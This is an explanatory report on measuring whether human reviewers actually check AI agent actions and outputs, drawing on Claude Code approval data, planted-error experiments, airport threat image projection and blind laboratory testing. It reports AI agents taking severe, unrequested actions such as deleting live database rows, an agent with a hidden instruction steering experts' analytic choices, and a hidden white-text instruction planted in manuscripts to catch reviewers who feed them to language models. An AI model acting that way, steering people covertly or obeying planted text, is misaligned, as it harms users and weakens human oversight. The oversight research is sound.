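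But plans and commands differ too much for the gap in their rejection rates to measure inattention. A plan contains many choices that sensible people disagree on, and a user may reject a sound plan just to request a change. Users who ask for a plan are also already thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt may interrupt them while they are doing something else. Even people who read every command carefully would probably reject more plans than commands.

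Comparing safe and risky commands would be more informative. If users approve a command that deletes a database as quickly and as often as one that lists files, they are probably not reading the prompts. Researchers detect mindless reading in much the same way, by checking whether readers' eyes still linger on difficult words. Claude Code's optional record of waiting times would allow such a comparison, but Anthropic's published approval rates don't separate commands by risk.

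### Standing permissions and interruptions

An approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, and many Claude Code users have turned some prompts off. According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned off all prompts or told the software not to ask again about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

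These permissions make the 97% harder to interpret. A narrow rule, such as one that allows only test runs, removes safe prompts, so the prompts the user still sees are riskier on average. A rule that allows any Python program also removes dangerous prompts. Under either rule, a single decision by the user may let the agent run hundreds of commands that no human approves individually.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when needed, so more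 automatic approval does not necessarily mean they have given up oversight.

An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because people seldom stop an agent unless they have seen something they dislike. But the increase in interruptions among experienced users doesn't show that they pay more attention overall. Users who review every command can object by rejecting one, while users with automatic approval have to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise as small, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

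The number of interruptions also depends on how often the agent needs correcting. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have watched just as closely and found less to correct.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for severity.

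Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of that severity or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The main problem is that these are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it flagged in each group. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of a million sessions with manual approval and 4,000 of a million with auto mode, the percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 96 with auto mode. Auto mode would then be more dangerous overall, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions contained serious harm.

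Users also chose which mode to work in. Someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because mistakes there can do serious harm, so more of the manual sessions may have carried that risk. People who share their data may differ from those who don't, and the grading model may have made mistakes.

Even if manual approval leads to more harm, the comparison doesn't show that users approved the harmful actions without inspecting them. Some may have read the command and misjudged it. In sessions with standing permissions, the harmful command may have run without an approval prompt.

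### Reviewers who know the metric

A log is most useful when reviewers have no reason to influence it. Utah's system recorded timestamps as part of handling warrants, but the times soon became a public issue. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) quoted Connor Boyack, president of the advocacy group Libertas, who accepted that a judge could review a short warrant in 30 seconds but was troubled that some multi-page warrants had taken no longer. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) then reported on a proposal to make judges prove that they read warrants. The courts objected that there was no evidence that judges had violated anyone's rights.

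It is difficult to design software that proves a reviewer has read an item. If the software required three minutes per warrant, a judge could open one and do something else. If it required scrolling to the end, a judge could scroll without reading. Locking the approve button for the first 20 seconds might encourage some people to read, but the log would then no longer contain two-second approvals, which show that a reviewer did not read the item.

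Targets can also make reviews worse. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had handled, which gave them no reason to slow down. A company worried about high approval rates might set a minimum number of rejections, but reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless items at random.

Patterns across many items are harder to fake than a single number. A reviewer who leaves every item open for exactly three minutes, whether it has 50 words or 5,000, will stand out in the log. But a reviewer who knows about this check can leave longer items open for more time.

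Organisations can reduce the incentive to fake longer review times by using short times only to choose which approvals to examine again. De Figueiredo and colleagues re-examined 40 warrants that judges had approved in less than a minute. A second reader can judge whether the approval was sound, and a reviewer who had a good reason for deciding in 20 seconds has a chance to explain it.

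## Experiments that plant errors for reviewers to catch

A log may show that a reviewer approved 97 of 100 items, but not how many of the 100 should have been rejected. If researchers plant an error in an item, they know the item should be rejected and can count every approval of it as a miss.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on the permission prompts in Claude Code, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

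Human reviewers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both blocked, only one blocked, and neither blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

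The right-hand column shows how often the testers caught what the software missed. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped six of them, about 5%. If the testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Requiring both a tester and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers who knew that software had already screened the commands might have done better or worse.

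Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they blocked 3% of harmless commands, the share of prompts that ordinary users reject, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is weak but better than guessing. If they blocked harmless commands as often as dangerous ones, their d′ would be zero. If auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless commands, the rate at which it blocked Anthropic employees' real actions, its d′ would be about 3.9.

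Some testers who approved a dangerous command may have inspected it but misunderstood it, or decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how many testers should have recognised the danger.

Developers working on their own projects have more to lose than the testers did, which should make them more careful, but the testers knew they were being evaluated. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, argue that tests with planted flaws plausibly overstate how much people catch in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 39% of the hidden defects, which were probably harder to spot than a dangerous command. But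 those participants had to hand over working code, and the instructions warned them that the automatic checks were limited.

Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. Other researchers would need the commands, the instructions to testers and the false alarm rate to check the finding properly. Still, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode, so auto mode would probably still have come out ahead if the design had moderate flaws.

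The result also applies only to people approving commands as they work. AI companies employ other reviewers to read records of agent activity that monitoring software has flagged. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test from any company of how well these reviewers catch planted flaws.

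### Decline over a session

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat.

Approval fatigue could explain this, but so could differences between the testers, since each met only one dangerous command. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start. If sessions lasted an hour, a tester who took 90 seconds per prompt, including the work in between, would see 40 prompts and never enter the late group, while one who took 30 seconds would see 120. The late group would then consist of people who approve quickly, and its catch rate would be low even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command or how long sessions lasted, so this explanation remains possible.

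If individual testers did get worse, tiredness is only one possible cause. Another is that someone who has just seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. Rest would help a tired tester, but it wouldn't change that expectation.

Researchers could measure the decline directly by giving each tester several dangerous commands at random points. But a tester who catches the first one will probably start looking for more. Using one command per tester avoids this, but then researchers can't follow how any one tester changes over time.

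### Checking figures that an AI extracted

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 paid online participants in the United States each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and knew the right answers from an earlier expert review. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

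The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error.

| What was wrong with the figure | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| A typing error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Reviewers can catch the first two kinds of error just by comparing the figure with the table. To catch the third, they must apply a rule, such as that the figure must cover the whole company. Most people missed errors of the third kind even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A single catch rate for all AI errors would not show this difference between kinds of error.

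Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. In a table from the company BlackBerry, the figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people accepted the figure. An organisation that counted rejections as a sign of careful review would have credited the other 79% for their mistake.

Review time did little to distinguish good checks from bad ones. People spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong figures and 55 seconds on tables with correct ones. The average was also 55 seconds whether their answer was right or wrong. A person's total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy. When the researchers controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, slower people caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

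### Doctors and teachers

Online workers paid a small fee may know and care little about emissions. Two experiments suggest that professionals checking work in their own field also miss many errors, though they should do better than the online workers.

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary-care doctors to answer patients' messages in a simulated inbox. An AI system had supposedly drafted the replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged.

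Those two figures imply that doctors edited about a quarter of the faulty replies but sent them with the error still in place. These doctors had evidently read at least part of the draft, so an edit is poor evidence that someone checked the whole message. The percentages are rough because they come from only 20 doctors.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people treat an AI's mistakes differently from a colleague's. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. They saw the same student work with a mark that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and the researchers told them at random that the mark came from an AI system or another teacher. The teachers could then revise the mark.

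Labelling the original mark as an AI's rather than a colleague's made little difference when the mark was too lenient. When it was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they believed an AI had given the original. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh mark 10 points too low on average, they would leave an AI's 12.2 points too low. Fewer teachers may have corrected the AI's mark, or they may have corrected it by less.

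Because the work and the mark were identical, the difference must come from the label. Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it can't measure the false alarm rate, which is how often teachers change correct marks. The label made a difference only for harsh marks, whereas a general reluctance to change an AI's marks should have affected lenient ones too. Megalokonomou attributes this to people taking strictness as a sign of competence when it comes from an AI. If so, the teachers may have read the student's work with equal care under both labels and then trusted the AI's judgement over their own.

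### Errors inserted into journal manuscripts

Medical journals planted errors in papers to test their reviewers long before AI systems wrote drafts. These reviewers are experts who read a paper closely enough to write a report on it, so the results give some idea of what people miss even when they are looking for faults.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

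One group received the paper in the usual way, unaware of the study. They did not differ significantly from the others in how many weaknesses they found. This is some evidence that people don't check much harder when they know they are in an experiment, at least when the task already requires a written report.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-study package or no training, and sent them three papers in turn. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect.

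These averages understate what the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other eight, and some may have seen a problem and thought it too minor to mention. In Schroter's study, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper pointed out that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. A reviewer of AI output who only approves or rejects also needs only one sufficient reason to reject, so the share of faulty items rejected is a fairer measure than the share of faults listed.

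### Errors visible only across many cases

Some faults are visible only across many items. The University of Washington (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but when the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time. A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time may have little reason to object, since a single shortlist can favour one group by chance.

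DHInsights reports an experiment with doctors by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues, in which an AI system misclassified how well patients would respond to a treatment. In one version, patients recovered exactly as often without the treatment as with it, but the doctors didn't notice, even with the evidence in front of them. They did no better than people without medical training had done in an earlier experiment.

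### Experts who follow an agent's preferences

Reviewers may also have to approve choices that have no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) tested how much an AI agent influences these choices. Fifty specialists in causal inference used Claude Code to analyse an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and had to recommend either expanding or ending it.

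Each analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. One decision, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its crop yield per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

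The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If x is the share of decisions that the agent's preference settled, and the specialists matched it half the time in the rest, then

x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.86

which gives x = 0.72. The agent's preference therefore settled about 72% of the decisions, assuming that nobody chose an option just to contradict it. Specialists who had already taken a side were also much more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed, by 53 percentage points.

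The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent also had a randomly chosen preference for expanding or ending the programme, but this preference had no statistically significant effect. Taken together, however, the agent's preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe this second analysis as exploratory. According to KIberblick, they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though an effect as large as 72 points is unlikely to depend on that.

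When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Their explanations alone would have revealed little about the source of their choices, as with the estate agents who denied that the asking price had swayed them.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than a missed fault

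The specialists in the 86% study may have inspected the agent's arguments and found them convincing. Either option was defensible, so a specialist who checked carefully could still have agreed with the agent every time. The specialists also remembered most of their decisions accurately afterwards, which suggests they were paying attention. A reviewer who understands a dangerous command, by contrast, has a clear reason to reject it.

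Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a reviewer inspected an item, and that anyone who doesn't inspect an item approves it. If a is the chance that someone who does inspect it will also approve it, then the chance that a reviewer who approved it had inspected it is

a / (a + 1)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a reviewer inspects an item, and that a reviewer who doesn't inspect it always approves it. If the item contains a plain error that people almost always recognise when they look, perhaps 5% of reviewers who inspect it will still approve it. An approval then lowers the chance that the reviewer inspected the item to about 5%. If the item is a judgement call that would persuade 75% of careful people, an approval lowers that chance only to 43%, so a single approval is very weak evidence about whether the reviewer looked.

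The same formula applies to faults that are hard to recognise. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people missed 69% of the figures that broke the rules. If careful reviewers missed them at that rate, an approval would lower the chance that the reviewer had inspected the figure only to 41%, which is hardly more informative than agreement on a judgement call. To find out whether reviewers look at all, an organisation should plant faults that anyone who looks would recognise, because harder faults also test whether reviewers understand what they see.

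The 86% figure is still worrying because it shows that a person's approval may add little independent judgement, even if they inspect the work. If many teams use the same model, its preferences could push them all towards the same conclusions. Pistillo and colleagues cite the figure in proposing that AI companies plant flawed proposals among the major decisions that people must authorise, and measure how many of the flawed proposals those people override. That would be a better test of rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer could reasonably approve a defensible proposal but should override a flawed one.

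Following the agent may also have been sensible, because an expert who has watched it avoid mistakes has some reason to trust it on a close decision. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the typical analysis took 65 minutes with AI and 90 without.

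### What raised catch rates

In the emissions experiment, detection depended most on the type of error. People caught 82% of typing errors but 31% of figures that broke the rules, and no change the researchers made to working conditions had nearly as large an effect. This suggests that showing reviewers what they need to compare, side by side, may help more than urging them to concentrate, though the experiment did not test that directly.

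Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly changed the criterion, which is how much evidence people wanted before rejecting a figure. An organisation that cares most about missed faults could let reviewers reject an item with one click and ask someone else to correct it, as Beck and colleagues suggest.

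People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes a week earlier, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall.

Part of that advantage may come from the test itself, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. A person who rejected everything would have scored 57%. If a reviewer rejected an extra 10% of both sound and faulty items, their accuracy would rise by about 1.4 percentage points on this test but fall by 9.4 points in work where 3% of items are faulty. Sceptics might therefore catch more faults in everyday work but make more mistakes in total.

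General scepticism about AI may not carry over to particular decisions either. Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the Greek teachers said they distrusted AI. Monash Business School adds that teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh mark from an AI.

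Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no clear difference to accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. Seeing errors early didn't help either. People who saw three wrong figures in the first three tables did as well afterwards as those who saw three correct ones. Since wrong figures were common in the rest of the test, this doesn't show how people would react to a rare error after a long run of correct items.

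More time to research an answer can strengthen a mistaken belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to judge answers that an AI model from 2023 had given to difficult questions on law, surgery and translation. The freelancers knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they could check its claims online. After checking, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also received questions from the model to guide their research, but this gave them no overall advantage.

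Showing people the case for both sides had more promise. In an earlier version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report a preliminary experiment with 192 people, half of whom saw AI-written arguments for each of two possible answers. The arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall, people who saw them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for people who saw no such arguments. The model alone scored 75%, so people who accepted all its answers would have done at least as well on average while catching none of its mistakes.

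## Planted errors in everyday work, from airports to laboratories

The experiments described so far were short, and most participants knew they were in a study. Some employers instead plant errors in ordinary work, and keep doing it for years. Airports add fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and laboratories receive fake samples and fake criminal cases. These programmes face problems that seldom arise in a short experiment. For example, staff can learn to recognise the tests, and planted items could end up in real use.

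### Fake weapons on real X-rays

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each bag needs a search. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a screener's ordinary decisions reveal little about whether they would catch one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds stored images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe the system, which works roughly like this:

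1. A passenger's bag goes through the machine, and the software selects it at random for a test.
2. The software takes a stored image of a gun, for example, and chooses a position and angle for it in the bag.
3. It merges the two images. The gun's colour and brightness have to suit the material and density of whatever overlaps it, and both images need the same edge sharpening.
4. The screener decides whether the bag is harmless.
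5. The software reveals the test and records a hit or a miss.

The passenger's bag still needs a proper check, since it could contain a real weapon too.

Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to work if their catch rate for projected weapons falls below a minimum. The projections also give screeners regular feedback and make weapons appear more often, which helps people notice them.

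As with any reviewer, the catch rate has to be read together with the false alarm rate, but even d′, which combines the two, can mislead. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 screeners inspect 128 images, sometimes as usual and sometimes with instructions to flag bags more readily. Flagging more readily lowered their d′, although their ability had presumably not changed. A likely reason is that some weapons are much harder to see than others, whereas the usual formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for bags with and without weapons. The researchers recommend also calculating

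d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

with s set to 0.5. Suppose a screener catches 70% of weapons with 2% false alarms, then becomes more suspicious and catches 82% with 10% false alarms. Their d′ falls from 2.6 to 2.2, as if they had got worse, but d_a stays at about 2.0.

### How realistic the images look

If screeners can tell that an image is a test, their catch rate partly measures how well they recognise tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues first asked nine screeners what made projections look fake. Five said the software sometimes positioned weapons badly, so a gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. Four mentioned weapons placed where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. None had noticed a sound or delay that gave a test away.

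Another 51 screeners then rated 600 test images from 14 machines at one European airport. At least 12 people rated each image on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a fault as present if the rounded average was 5 or more.

| Fault | All images | Weapon in a bag | Weapon among loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely position | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Artificial-looking angle | 15% | 6% | 25% |
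| Either of these (an "artefact") | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any of the above | 34% | 8% | 65% |

The 24% doesn't measure how often screeners recognise tests at work, because the raters knew that every image was a test, had practised looking for faults and could press a button to outline the weapon. When asked more generally whether the weapon looked artificial, they agreed for only 14% of the images. But they could report only the faults they consciously noticed.

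Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected weapons. This probably overstates how many real weapons they would catch, because 34% of the projected images looked unrealistic, and badly placed weapons should be easier to find. But even if the screeners caught all of those, they also caught 54 of every 66 others, or 82%. A real attacker might still hide a weapon better than the software does.

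Comparisons between screeners are safer, because those who do well on projections also tend to do well on certification tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest putting more of the projected weapons in bags, where they look more realistic, but keeping some in trays so that screeners don't stop paying attention to trays. An organisation that plants errors in AI output has the same reason not to put them all where they blend in best.

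### Scores that nobody collected

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs airport screening in the United States. Its local directors must check projection scores every month and send anyone who scores below a target for more training. *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection data in the 2013 fiscal year.

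Some airports had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the projection software, so TSA had switched projection off for long periods. Some older machines couldn't upload scores automatically, and local staff hadn't sent them in by hand. TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported. Screeners at an airport with projection switched off had no planted weapons to miss, so the absence of bad scores there was not evidence that they were inspecting bags carefully.

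TSA used the incomplete data to decide which images had become too easy and which might be unrealistically hard. It did not look for national trends, which might have revealed a kind of weapon that screeners everywhere missed. TSA officials saw projection mainly as a tool for local managers, and officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said they used the scores to plan training. GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete data and lists that recommendation as implemented.

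### Real objects at checkpoints

TSA also sends testers through checkpoints posing as passengers, with a simulated bomb or other threat item hidden on their body or in their luggage. Local staff ran many of these tests. In the 2015 fiscal year, TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and screeners did worse against the contractor's testers. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated how well screeners performed. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

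TSA then sent teams from headquarters to run the same tests as the local teams. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* compared the two sets of results over three six-month periods in 2017 and 2018. In every period, checkpoint screeners caught a smaller share of the headquarters teams' items than of the local teams' items, and the gap was larger than TSA allows if results are to count as reliable. The size of the gap is classified. Screeners passed every local test that GAO's auditors watched, but failed many of the headquarters tests.

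The auditors saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew about a test because officials used the same bag every time.

Recognition may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams assembled their own test bags, partly from items they bought, and some of these bags may have been easier to catch. For checked luggage, the local and headquarters results agreed closely enough to meet TSA's standard. This may be because the people who screen checked luggage don't usually see who brought it.

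Another TSA office, which looks for weaknesses in the whole screening system, takes more care to keep its tests secret. Its testers have detailed cover stories and must wait a set period before returning to an airport. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because news of a test spreads from one checkpoint to the next. The office also excludes results from screeners who have faced the same item before. AI reviewers who share a workplace or a chat channel could warn each other just as quickly.

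A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that a screener was inattentive. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security runs separate covert tests, and DHS OIG's *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) said they continued to reveal "persistent and troubling problems". A local television report, WFTV's *Why is the TSA failing so many security tests?*, says that TSA failed 95% of the tests in one earlier undercover operation. But the inspector general's 2015 tests also covered equipment and procedures, so some items may have got through because a scanner missed them. A checkpoint can therefore fail many covert tests even if its screeners catch most projected weapons.

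Even when the screener is at fault, the test result doesn't show why. TSA asks its testers to attribute each failure to the screener lacking knowledge, lacking skill or not giving the procedure enough importance. The last is the closest to rubber-stamping. GAO found that headquarters testers chose one of the three causes by default after ruling out the other two, but for security reasons it does not say which one.

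### Declared and blind laboratory samples

Laboratories take proficiency tests, in which they analyse a sample whose contents the organiser already knows. Staff know they are handling a test sample if the test is declared, but in a blind test the sample arrives disguised as ordinary work.

*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how declared tests can make a laboratory's everyday work look more accurate than it is. Staff may measure the test sample several times and report the average, even though they measure ordinary samples only once. Suppose a laboratory's single measurements have a standard deviation of 5%, and the test allows an error of up to 10%. About 5% of single measurements would fail, but averaging four measurements halves the standard deviation, and fewer than one average in 10,000 would fail. Anecdotally, some laboratories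 also stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study that sent laboratories both declared test samples and blind ones that resembled routine work. The laboratories made more false negatives and more false positives on the blind samples. Greater reluctance to report a positive result would, by itself, have reduced false positives, so the rise in both kinds of error suggests that staff worked more carefully when they knew about the test.

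Artificial samples can also make a laboratory look worse than it is. Freeze-drying, for instance, may introduce errors that don't occur with patients' samples.

As at the airports, a poor test result leaves the cause unknown, but an expert can investigate it. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how staff from the US Centers for Disease Control visited laboratories that had done badly in mailed tests. They used carefully checked samples to find where errors arose in each laboratory's procedures, then helped correct them. Pistillo and colleagues cite laboratory testing and threat image projection as precedents for testing human reviewers at AI companies.

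### Fake cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center runs one of the best-documented blind testing programmes. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* says the laboratory rose "from the ashes of a notorious public failure of justice". Since 2015, its quality staff have slipped fake cases into the ordinary workload. These cases have invented suspects, real case numbers from the police system and evidence whose correct result the staff know. Their target is about 5% of the cases each section completes.

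Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed 901 fake cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. They spotted 31 of 284 drug cases, 13 of 381 blood alcohol cases and only one of 107 fingerprint comparisons. Small details usually gave the tests away:

- The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer.
- Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together.
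- Two analysts who worked near each other received the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical.
- A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it.
- The custody record for one item showed that the quality staff had handled it.

One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

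The quality staff responded by writing more messily, sometimes with their other hand, and giving similar drug cases to analysts who don't sit next to each other. They also began using real drugs that the police were about to destroy. Another 40 of the 901 cases were second opinions that firearms examiners knew were part of the programme. The remaining 810 cases apparently passed as real, though analysts may have recognised some without saying so.

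The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory, but in one drug case the supervisor and the analyst both missed a ticked box on the form that asked for fingerprint processing. Both were supposed to look for the tick. The laboratory added a third check.

The results of a blind test also depend on what counts as a satisfactory answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 fake cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. Pairs of examiners agreed on each conclusion. They never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But of the 529 comparisons with a definite right answer, they called 225, or 43%, inconclusive. For items from different guns, they called 74% of comparisons inconclusive. (The paper's own overall figure of 40.3% also includes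 29 items that were unsuitable for comparison.)

The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" if the marks on an item don't support a firmer answer, and it had made some cases difficult on purpose. The results are therefore good evidence that examiners avoid false matches, but weaker evidence that they can recognise when two items came from different guns. Similarly, a reviewer of AI output who is allowed to answer "unsure" could finish a test without wrongly approving anything and still identify few of the faults.

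### Hidden marks for peer reviewers

A planted mark can also reveal that a reviewer has used an AI to do the job. A conference that wants people to write its peer reviews could hide an instruction for language models in each manuscript, perhaps in white text on a white page, to include an unusual phrase in the review. If the phrase appears, the reviewer has probably given the file to a model. Choosing a different phrase for each manuscript from a list of thousands makes an accidental match very unlikely.

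A phrase planted through a hidden line in a manuscript can show that a reviewer had a model write the review, but not whether the reviewer read the manuscript. It would expose someone who read closely, formed an opinion and then had a model write it up, but miss someone who glanced at the abstract and typed three careless sentences. It would also miss a reviewer whose model ignored the hidden line, or who noticed the phrase and deleted it. A review without the phrase is therefore no evidence that anyone read the manuscript.

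### Deceiving staff

Planted errors deceive the people checking the work, who may resent it. An employer can limit the deception by telling staff that the programme exists and hiding only which items are tests. Houston's analysts know about the fake cases, and the laboratory says the results help them when they testify in court. TSA staff meet screeners after each covert test to discuss the screeners' performance.

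Announcing a programme of planted errors may change how people work. That is partly the aim, since reviewers who can't tell tests from real items have to check everything to do well. But the catch rate then measures how reviewers perform while the programme is running, and it could fall if the programme ended.

People outside the team may need to be told about each test. Houston's fake cases carry the names of real police officers, several of whom have agreed to this. The quality staff tell the named officer about each one, in case an analyst calls with a question. TSA notifies the airport's security director and the local police before testers arrive with fake bombs.

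### Keeping planted errors out of real use

A missed test should not cause the harm the reviewer is there to prevent. Threat image projection largely avoids this problem because the weapon exists only on the screen, as did the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

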